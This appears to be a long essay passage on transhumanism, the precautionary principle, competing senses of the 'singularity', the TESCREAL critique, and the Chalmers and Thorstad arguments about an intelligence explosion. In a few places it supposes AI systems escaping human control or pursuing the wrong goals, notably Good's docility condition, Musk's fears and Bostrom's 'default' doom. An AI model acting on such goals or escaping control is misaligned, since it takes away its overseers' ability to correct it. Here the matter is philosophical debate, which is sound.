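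The practical difficulty with moral enhancement is that it would have to work very well. If a drug halved everyone's chance of releasing the virus, the yearly risk in the example would fall only from 63 to 39 per cent. Controls on dangerous materials might achieve more, and would not require anyone to change their character. As Persson and Savulescu recognised, the argument also applies to ordinary scientific progress, but it does show that a capacity can be good for nearly everyone who has it and still make the world worse.

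### Precaution and the freedom to innovate

Regulators rarely know in advance how dangerous a new technology will be, so many appeal to the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

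Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative. He wanted regulators to place a high value on the freedom to innovate, to count the benefits that restrictions would prevent, and to keep restrictions proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm. The principle puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction.

A hypothetical pill slows ageing, and ten thousand volunteers have taken it for five years without serious harm. Doctors expect it to give each user five more healthy years, but it has a 10 per cent chance of causing dementia after two decades and leaving each user ten healthy years worse off than without it. The expected gain is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 healthy years per user.

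The strong precautionary principle would keep the pill off the market until its makers had shown that it did not cause dementia, which might take another fifteen years. Many people who would have benefited would die or become frail in the meantime. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution often forbids every option, as it would here, because withholding the pill also threatens serious and irreversible harm. More's principle would probably allow sales to adults who understood the risk. The weak precautionary principle could allow them too, with a register of users, regular brain scans and a limit on early sales. This seems the best policy for informed volunteers, and it would also produce the missing evidence on whether the pill causes dementia.

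Now suppose the treatment is a harmless-looking virus that spreads from person to person and slows ageing in everyone it infects. The expected gain per person is still 3.5 years, but people can no longer refuse the treatment and nobody can withdraw it. If the suspicion about dementia is correct, almost the whole population will become ill at about the same time, with hardly anyone left to care for them, a possibility the average doesn't show. More's requirement of proportionality might lead him to oppose the release as well, but those who want to release the virus should have to justify the risk to the people exposed, who shouldn't first have to prove that it is dangerous.

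Bostrom is stricter about the worst outcomes. He expects some disasters on the way to a posthuman future, as there would be without one, but says that people must avoid an existential catastrophe "at any cost". He calls global security the most fundamental and "nonnegotiable" requirement of the transhumanist project. He bases this on transhumanist values, since nobody can explore posthuman ways of living if humanity is extinct or has permanently lost its potential. He prefers speed only when other things are equal, so he would not accept speed that endangers everyone.

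This version of transhumanism therefore limits the change it recommends. Bostrom can't mean that people must never take an existential risk, because avoiding change may also carry some risk, and elsewhere in the same essay he writes of avoiding "unacceptable" risks. He does not say how large a risk is acceptable or who should decide, so two people could accept all his values and still disagree about whether a particular technology should go ahead.

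## How transhumanism and the singularity are related

The enhancements discussed so far would change people, while most forecasts of a singularity are about machines. Whether those forecasts come true does not depend on whether living for three hundred years is desirable. Yet Kurzweil and many others both support transhumanism and expect a singularity, and critics often attack the two views together. How well the views fit together depends partly on what someone means by a singularity.

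### Three senses of "singularity"

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) distinguishes three ideas called "the singularity". Each has a modest version, the "core claim", and a bolder one, the "strong claim".

Kurzweil's idea is accelerating change. People use existing technology to make new technology, so change speeds up, and anyone who expects the next fifty years to bring about as much change as the last fifty will underestimate it. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so that people can predict fairly precisely when something like artificial intelligence will arrive. Kurzweil's own date for the singularity is 2045, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a machine that can do more or less whatever a human mind can.)

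Vinge describes the singularity as a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Human brains have produced all the progress in history, and once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind from anything people know. In the strong version of this claim, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because you could only know what a superhuman mind will do if you were at least as clever, just as you could only know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move if you played as well as it does.

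Yudkowsky shares Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence helps produce further improvements. The strong claim is that this process resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to an average of 0.9 others, one improvement would result in ten in total, including itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). If the average were 1.1, the total would keep growing until it reached physical limits.

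Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099, long after smarter-than-human machines arrive, means predicting a period that is unpredictable under Vinge's strong claim. It also assumes that progress would continue at its old pace after machines had taken over the research, which contradicts the strong claim about an intelligence explosion.

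*Three Major Singularity Schools* calls Vinge's sense the original one. That is true of the phrase "technological singularity", but Ulam had used the word "singularity" decades earlier to mean something closer to accelerating change.

The paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks any singularity hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. For Kurzweil the quantity might be computing power, and for Good it is machine intelligence. Vinge's horizon hardly fits this scheme because it doesn't require acceleration. A single superhuman mind could make the future unpredictable even if it never improved. So if computing power stopped accelerating, that would weaken Kurzweil's forecast but might not affect Vinge's.

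Writers still conflate the different senses of "singularity". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an intelligence explosion and then says that AI development will from that point be out of human control and hard to predict. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument. According to the critical podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, in *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in August 2026 that we are already in the singularity. This is quite plausible if he meant accelerating change, but if he meant an intelligence explosion, it would need evidence that AI systems are improving their successors by more at each step. If he meant the strong form of Vinge's horizon, he could not consistently make any predictions about what comes next.

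### Holding one view without the other

Kurzweil expects the singularity and holds transhumanist views, whatever he thinks of the label. Globaia quotes his 2006 promise that people will transcend "our frail bodies with all their limitations".

Max More accepts transhumanism but not the singularity. In a conversation published as *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he recalled that he was dissatisfied with human limits before he took any interest in accelerating technology. He has since become one of the better-known doubters of the singularity among transhumanists. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes his complaint that the idea is "a little bit too 'singular'", because it assumes that many different technologies will take off together at the same pace. He thinks a "surge", or a series of them, is more likely. In a surge, a technology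 improves exponentially for a while and then gradually levels off.

A technology that doubles in performance every two years improves about a thousandfold in twenty years, which is enormous but finite. If each doubling instead took half as long as the one before, the doublings would take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … years, which adds up to four, so infinitely many would fit into four years. More has this sort of curve in mind when he says that a singularity implies an infinite rate of change in a finite time. No real process could follow it to the end. An early contributor to *comments on Vinge's Singularity* made the same point in terms of physics, arguing that a little resistance makes any singularity finite and that there is always some resistance, such as glitches and power failures.

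But few people who forecast a singularity mean it that literally, and a surge could still transform the world before levelling off. The early part of a surge also looks much like the early part of an exponential curve, so people can't tell from rapid progress today which one they are living through.

More returned to the subject in 2025 with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, the first in a series of essays in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. The brakes he describes are economic, social, organisational and psychological. A reader of the second essay commented that American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. Those figures work out to about 2.1 and 1.7 per cent a year. Someone replied that recent decades admittedly do little to support a smooth exponential, but that many enthusiasts expect a sudden break in the trend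 instead. The figures weaken the case for accelerating change, but they are hardly evidence about an explosion, since they stop in 2020, before the AI systems that might set one off.

Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay for *Wired*, that computers would probably be powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. But he feared that the robots might replace the human species, doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be human, and urged researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist best known for her research on the harms of AI, both opposes the transhumanist ideal and distrusts the promise that AGI is about to arrive.

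| | Expects a singularity | Doubts the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Favours transhumanism | Kurzweil: people will transcend their bodies, with a singularity in 2045 | More: people should overcome ageing and other limits, but progress will probably come in surges |
| Does not favour it | Joy: machines may soon surpass people, which is a reason to stop | Gebru: the ideal is harmful and the promises are not credible |

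These four people don't quite prove that neither view entails the other, because people can contradict themselves, but it is hard to find a contradiction in what More or Joy believes. Such combinations are common among less famous people too. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, reports that many effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) finds that experts who agree that AGI is approaching disagree openly about whether it will be beneficial or harmful.

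More also separates the speed of change from who controls it. He describes ten futures by combining five degrees of change, from technological regression to a full singularity, with two ways of bringing it about, voluntary and authoritarian. A transhumanist who cares about morphological freedom could reasonably prefer a voluntary surge to an authoritarian singularity, even if the singularity led to longer lives sooner.

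### Premises that connect them

If the two views are independent, something else must explain why so many people hold both. One explanation is the premise that the mind is a kind of computation. In the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) considers transhumanism's core argument to be about the mind more than the body. If minds are computations, a machine could have a mind, and a human mind could in principle move to a computer. Bostrom introduces uploading on this condition.

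The forecast requires a much weaker version of this premise than uploading does. A superintelligent machine only has to solve problems better than people can. It might do so without being conscious, and it doesn't have to be the same person as anyone. An upload is useful to the person being uploaded only if it is conscious and is still that person. Progress in AI is therefore good evidence that machines can reason, but very little evidence about whether a person would survive uploading.

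Another connection is the hope that superintelligence would provide the means of enhancement. A machine much cleverer than any biologist might work out how to stop ageing in a few years. This possibility gives transhumanists a reason to care about superintelligence, though biologists might also slow ageing without it. It doesn't give transhumanists a reason to welcome every superintelligence. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes the line in full, including the condition, in the essay reprinted as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

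Critics see a political danger in the hope that more intelligence will solve every other problem. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes a politics that puts intelligence-increasing technologies first for this reason, and whose supporters claim to have moved beyond left and right. But a more intelligent machine would not settle who should get a scarce treatment, because people disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.

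Kurzweil also expects people to merge with machines. If they did, the greater intelligence would include people, and much of the difference between enhancing people and building something to surpass them would disappear.

### Promises about an unpredictable future

If nothing after the singularity is predictable, as the strong version of Vinge's horizon claims, then nobody can be sure of a transhumanist future. Kurzweil has said that illness as we know it "will be eradicated", but he could not know that. Nor could anyone know that the singularity will bring posthuman lives worth having, or that people will still be around to have them. Pessimists could not predict extinction either.

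A transhumanist could respond by giving up the strong claim, and there are good reasons to. Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians' mailing list, argued in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) that people could still draw simple conclusions about minds far beyond their own, just as ants can predict some of what humans do. For example, an ordinary player cannot say where Deep Blue will move but can say with some confidence that it will win.

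The player can make this prediction because they know Deep Blue was built to win. If its programmers had secretly built it to lose, it would use its skill to lose, and the prediction would be wrong. Similarly, knowing that a machine is superintelligent is not enough to predict that it will cure ageing. One would also have to know that this was its goal, or at least that it would do as people asked. Weakening the horizon therefore makes transhumanist promises possible only for someone who can say what goals the machines will have.

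Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* draws on the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote about "singular points" in nature and in human affairs. A rock balanced on a ridge may fall into either of two valleys, and a push too small to notice can decide which. Since prediction fails at such a point, Transpolitica argues that people need to act before events pass beyond human influence. This is sensible if people know the possible outcomes and have some idea which one their actions will favour. Otherwise, they would only be influencing events sooner, without knowing the likely result. The limit on prediction is therefore a better argument for learning more before the machines exist than for any particular programme.

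This conflicts with the claim that a desirable outcome is guaranteed, but not with transhumanism as a view about what is desirable. Bostrom writes that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism" and lists extinction among the possible results of the technologies he hopes for.

### Machines that surpass people

If machines surpassed humans in every respect but left humans unchanged, the world would contain posthuman capacities, since Bostrom's use of the term covers wholly artificial minds. It's much less clear that the transhumanist aim would be any closer.

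Bostrom imagines a choice between letting the present population go on living and having everyone instantly and painlessly killed and replaced by six billion new people. The new people would be very similar to the old ones, but not the same individuals. He says we should strongly resist the replacement, because six billion people would die against their will and human beings "are not disposable". For similar reasons, he would not be satisfied if new posthumans merely lived alongside existing people who had no chance to become posthuman.

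The thought experiment is only about killing, but successors might take over without killing anyone. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined something like this in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would work for people at first and later go their own way, while humans, like elderly parents, faded away. If those humans died of old age, Bostrom's objection to mass killing would not apply.

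His preference for enabling existing people still would. Building machines without human limits doesn't free existing people from theirs, and a machine that never had a human body hasn't overcome the limits of one. Moravec did offer people a way to join their mind children, in which a robot surgeon would replace the brain with a computer simulation, piece by piece, while the patient stayed awake. Anyone who survived that might have overcome their biological limits, but everyone else would have kept theirs and been succeeded by machines.

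But Bostrom also allows that we may want future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile, even if we can't become posthuman ourselves. This reason is impersonal, so it might apply to machines too. If a billion machines lived alongside an unchanged humanity, each with a better life than any human has had, the world might be far better on an impersonal view. On a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive, the machines would be an improvement only if they benefited those people. If the machines had no experiences, there would be no better lives to count on either view. A transhumanist can therefore find some value in successors, but they would not fulfil the central aim of letting people overcome their limits.

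In August 2014, Elon Musk tweeted his hope that we are "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (Arena Magazine, *The Silicon Man*). A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Alvy's *Superinteligencias futuras* (2015) gives the whole tweet in Spanish, including Musk's remark that this was unfortunately becoming more and more likely. By October 2026 he seemed less pessimistic. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he now thought humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, although he was still concerned about safety.

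That would be a success if the goal is for intelligence to spread through space, because the boot loader would have worked, but it may do nothing to help people live longer and understand more, if that was the goal.

Two months later, Musk gave an interview to the American magazine *Tablet*. The Chinese site Huxiu, which published a translation as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), summarises him as saying that humans may be only a start-up program for superintelligence but that he is still on the human team. Musk also described his break with Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk had worried about AI escaping human control, and Page had called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species.

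Page's charge would be fair against someone who thought a machine's suffering could not matter because it was a machine, but not against everyone who objects to being replaced. In Bostrom's example, the replacements are also human and replacing people is still wrong, so the objection can't depend on favouring one species over another.

*马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that Musk refuses to reduce people to a boot loader because nobody has yet verified that digital superintelligence is reliable, whereas humans have proved themselves on Earth. This argument for keeping humans is weaker than it sounds because it treats them as a backup system, which would no longer be needed if the machines turned out to be reliable. Bostrom's claim that people are not disposable would apply either way.

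### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres treat transhumanism and belief in the singularity as parts of a single ideology. Torres, who wrote the 2010 essay on biological limitations, says in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) that they were an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019. Gebru and Torres call the ideology TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want posthumans and intelligent machines to spread through the universe and remake it. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to reason better. Longtermists hold that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

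*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the argument that much of the drive to build AGI comes from values rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. On this account, many of the eugenicists' attitudes, including racism and ableism, remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their builders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

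Some of the historical links are solid. Julian Huxley's essay on transhumanism recommends education and beautiful towns, but soon afterwards, from 1959 to 1962, he was president of the British Eugenics Society. Globaia adds in its digest of the paper that leading figures on the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence in 1996, and that members worried the press might call them neo-Nazis.

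Transhumanists who defend genetic choice generally reject the old eugenics. *The New Eugenics of Transhumanism* (Lakshmanan, 2018), a feminist critique, notes that they want individuals rather than governments to decide. That is a real difference from forced sterilisation, but it may not reassure disabled people who expect many individuals to make the same choice.

Brennan objects mainly to treating the bundle as one creed, and compares it to liberal democracy. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree on voting and on the right to criticise rulers, but would be wrong to conclude that they have the same programme. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yudkowsky and Andreessen do share some controversial assumptions, such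 as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Max More also fits the acronym poorly, since he founded Extropianism but doubts the singularity.

Torres also links the movement to what they call Silicon Valley "pro-extinctionism". The label fits some people who welcome digital successors, but not Bostrom's thought experiment, which is meant to reject replacement. However, Bostrom's impersonal reason for favouring posthuman lives gives Torres's claim some support, because someone who counted only that reason might accept replacement.

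Even if all the paper's historical claims were true, they would not show that transhumanists are wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and that doesn't make correlations unreliable. Transhumanist claims have to be judged by what an extra century of health would be like for people and by whether machines are capable of setting off an intelligence explosion.

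Origins can still be a reason to check whether an old contempt has survived, if people once ranked human beings by worth and their intellectual heirs now rank minds by intelligence. The evidence has to come from what people now say and do, and the mailing list is better evidence than Huxley's presidency.

The critique is also partly about who should decide which risks to take. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think the bundle's influence undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of research on aligning AI with human aims. The moral objection may be right even if the intellectual one is wrong, because a small, wealthy group could be correct about the dangers of superintelligence and still have no right to choose the risks for everyone else.

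### The comparison with religion

Gebru and Torres also compare the bundle to religion. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on their paper, reports their argument that the bundle depends on a contrast between utopia and apocalypse, as Christianity does. It adds that the threat of apocalypse drives people in the movement to build AGI first, rather than stopping them from building it. Globaia's digest gives examples of both the utopian and apocalyptic views. David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, wants "paradise engineering throughout the universe", while Bostrom has called doom the "default outcome" if the machines have the wrong goals.

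People were already comparing the singularity to religion in 2007, when Yudkowsky complained about those who had picked up none of the three ideas and concluded that it was "geek religion". Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* introduces him alongside a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as two smart people with beliefs the interviewer finds preposterous. Transhumanists sometimes make the comparison themselves. Bostrom likens the worry that a posthuman would no longer be you to the question of whether a purified soul in heaven would still be the person who died. Musk repeated a joke to *Tablet* in which researchers keep asking their machines whether there is a God, until one replies that there is now, and he said that some people will end up worshipping superintelligence.

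Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in this. This is a fair reply about hope, but the comparison with prophecy is also about belief. Someone who longs for the end of illness and death may be too easily persuaded that it is coming soon. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, an age he could just about hope to reach.

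A forecast can sound like prophecy and still be true. In the 1950s, warnings that nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation in an afternoon sounded apocalyptic, but the weapons were real. A better test is whether forecasters give reasons that others can check and lose confidence when their dates pass. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument about machines designing machines did not depend on it. Missed dates would do more to undermine Kurzweil's method, because he offers it as a way to predict precise dates.

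The charge of wishful thinking also fits Kurzweil far better than Joy or Yudkowsky, who expect something they very much want to prevent. Fear can distort judgement too, but a critic would then need to explain the bias differently.

### Influence on what gets built

Gebru and Torres are most persuasive about influence. According to Globaia, the investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded, and the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, secured his investment after the 2010 Singularity Summit. *Making AI Inevitable* says singularitarianism went out of fashion but profoundly shaped how many technical experts think about AGI. People who have never called themselves transhumanists may have picked up from it the assumption that AGI is coming and that the only question is who builds it first. But Globaia cautions that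 many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies.

This history gives the forecasts a little unexpected support. Building superintelligence requires people to fund it and work on it, and transhumanist hopes seem to have persuaded some people to do both. Their enthusiasm makes the forecasts more likely to come true, but it would fund just as many computers if it were mistaken, and it can't settle whether the engineering will work.

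## Whether the limits of human brains support forecasts of superintelligence

People who forecast superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, often begin with the human brain. Evolution built it under tight constraints, they argue, so engineers who don't face those constraints should be able to build something better. To get from there to an intelligence explosion, a forecaster needs five claims:

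1. Biological facts such as skull size, energy use and signal speed hold human intelligence down.
2. These facts do not set a bound on intelligence in general.
3. Technology can get past them.
4. The resulting systems will build still better systems, without the returns shrinking too fast.
5. This will happen soon, or suddenly.

Transhumanists who count the brain's capacity as a biological limit have to believe that biology limits human intelligence, and those who hope for posthuman minds have to believe that better minds are possible. But the desirability of passing a limit is not evidence that engineers can pass it, and it doesn't show how hard the next improvement will be. Transhumanists' general expectation that technology will keep advancing has to rest on the history of technology, since nothing about the brain supports it.

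The biological facts are fairly well established. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal needs more than a millisecond to cross the brain. In the same time, light in an optical fibre travels about 250 kilometres. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can draw more than 100 million. How much each constraint matters is less clear. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, so a wider birth canal, which would have allowed larger brains, would not by itself have made our ancestors exceptionally intelligent.

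In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) accepts that physics limits intelligence, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to that limit. He also doubts that progress would stop because humans are at a local peak, where every small change to the brain makes it worse. He argues that minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are probably many ways to improve them, and that designers, unlike natural selection, can make large changes in one step.

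Some problems may still limit what greater intelligence can achieve. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow so quickly that no mind could predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a given afternoon next year. Intelligence could therefore rise far above the human level and yet add much less power in some fields than in others.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Bostrom suggested that humans may be missing better ways of living, just as chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions. Forecasters use the same comparison to suggest how much power a better mind would have. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated perhaps six or seven million years ago. Humans have since walked on the Moon, and the survival of chimpanzees now depends mostly on what humans allow. The argument is that if a fairly modest difference in brains had such large effects,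 another modest difference could have them too.

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is a good argument against the assumption that human minds are about as good as minds can get. A chimpanzee that assumed this about its own mind would be wrong, and humans have no better grounds for assuming it about theirs. The comparison therefore supports the claim that human biology sets no general limit on intelligence.

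The gap between chimpanzees and humans doesn't show that greater intelligence would bring a similar gain in power. Two species are too few to establish a trend, and the human advantage may come from crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once. Language is the obvious candidate, because it lets each generation start from what the last one learnt. Someone who grew up alone in a forest would probably not live much better than a chimpanzee, which suggests that much of the difference in power belongs to societies rather than individual brains. A single machine somewhat cleverer than Einstein might then achieve less than the comparison implies, though a million copies that instantly shared whatever they learnt might achieve more.

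The analogy also doesn't show that humans can produce a more intelligent successor. Natural selection produced every species on the ladder, and none of them tried to produce its successor, so the ladder contains no example of a mind building a better one. Chalmers draws a more useful argument from evolution. If a process without foresight could produce human intelligence, then people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He admits that one can resist this by supposing that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate.

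### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers wanted an argument clear enough that an opponent would have to say which part was wrong. He defines "AI" as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He then argues:

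1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each line of his argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. A limit on the capacity itself does not count, because his conclusion would be trivially true if "defeater" covered anything that might prevent superintelligence.

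He supports his opening premise with the evolutionary argument and an argument from emulation. In the second, he argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the simulation need not be conscious.

Chalmers calls the step from human-level AI to AI+, which exceeds human intelligence, the extension premise. Its plausibility depends on how people first make AI, because some methods are hard to improve. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but, as Chalmers observes, better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Machine learning, where a system improves by training on data,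 is easier to extend, because designers can usually improve the training method or train for longer. Since today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, the extension premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

The last premise is the intelligence explosion. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines were 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. But if the gain started at 10 per cent and halved with each generation, the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

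Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument, but he doubts that they would set in so quickly. He notes that Alan Turing differed only slightly from an average person on the scale of all possible minds, yet helped create the computer, while the average person designed nothing of the kind. He adds that even limited gains in intelligence could have some of the effects of an explosion if the machines also ran much faster.

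These forecasts assume that intelligence is one measurable quantity. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the IEET website that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and gave no reasons for moving from one to the next. The published paper does both, though describing an intelligence as being as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse gives no way to measure it. Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't require general intelligence. Suppose a narrower capacity, such as programming, amplifies itself because better programmers can build programs that are better programmers still. Programming ability would then explode, and so would any other abilities that were closely enough correlated with it. He sums this up as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity".

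This version is less tidy but more useful, because each part can fail separately. Programming ability might amplify itself while other abilities, such as making peace, improve very little. Or machines might be able to build better successors but never do so. Chalmers thought this last kind of failure was the most likely, particularly because people or machines might choose not to continue.

### Machines beyond the human range

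In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades. Whether AI has now reached human level depends on the task, and in some parts of mathematics and computer science it is well past human level.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Early in 2026, a leading Anthropic model solved under 10 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier. Its successor, Claude Fable 5, solved 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Those problems have known answers, but AI has also solved famous open ones. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would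 you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, so people still disagree about how much of the idea came from the machines. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November and was also found with AI.

The origin of the ideas is clearer in a result that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a deterministic method of finding one in time proportional to the network's size. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method in November, and wrote that the main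 ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They had checked, simplified and explained the work themselves.

These results strongly support the claim that technology can get past the limits of human brains, at least in some fields. They also show that engineers can do this without enlarging the brain, speeding up its nerves, or understanding it well enough to copy it.

The same systems are much less impressive at other tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading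 philosophical arguments.

A likely reason for the difference is that a computer can check a proof or run a program, and so can automatically reward a model for correct work during training, but can't easily reward good judgement about which question to ask. This is the failure of correlation that Chalmers had in mind, and it matters for an intelligence explosion because designing better AI requires both kinds of ability.

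### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence. But he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect their intelligence to then grow at an accelerating rate through many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad argues that such growth is rare and tends to stop. In 1960 a well-known paper fitted a curve to the history of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over eight billion. A forecast of this kind therefore needs a lot of evidence, and Thorstad gives several reasons to think that progress in AI will slow too.

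One of Thorstad's arguments is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept increasing its research effort, and by the end each doubling in chip density took about eighteen times as much effort as at the start. Thorstad stresses that the problems themselves get harder, so artificial researchers would face the same difficulty.

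A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation as much as they like but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the computation will never run more than ten times faster. AI research needs chips, factories and electricity as well as ideas, and it takes time to build a power station however clever its designer is. Physical laws will also stop some kinds of progress. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

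More computing power doesn't bring a proportionate increase in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil prospecting, which found that performance improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

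He is especially critical of the Turing example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it isn't evidence that returns would hold up after fifty rounds of improvement. It also treats intelligence as if it were the same as design ability, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been just as intelligent and didn't design a computer. Both criticisms seem right. They leave the example providing very little support for the proportionality thesis, though they don't show that the thesis is false.

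Some of Thorstad's evidence against forecasts of superintelligence is weaker than it looks. Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating, on which an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Whether chess computers have improved slowly or explosively therefore depends on whether one measures Elo or odds. Chalmers had already warned that the argument can succeed or fail depending on the scale used.

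The figures for Moore's law can also be used in reply. In those 43 years transistor counts doubled about twenty-one times while research effort doubled only about four times, or about five doublings of transistor counts for each doubling of effort. Ideas were getting harder to find, but if every doubling of transistor counts had also doubled research effort, the extra effort would have more than made up for this and progress would have accelerated. That didn't happen because chips were not doing the research. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion. Whether one occurs depends on whether each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to make up for the greater difficulty of the next.

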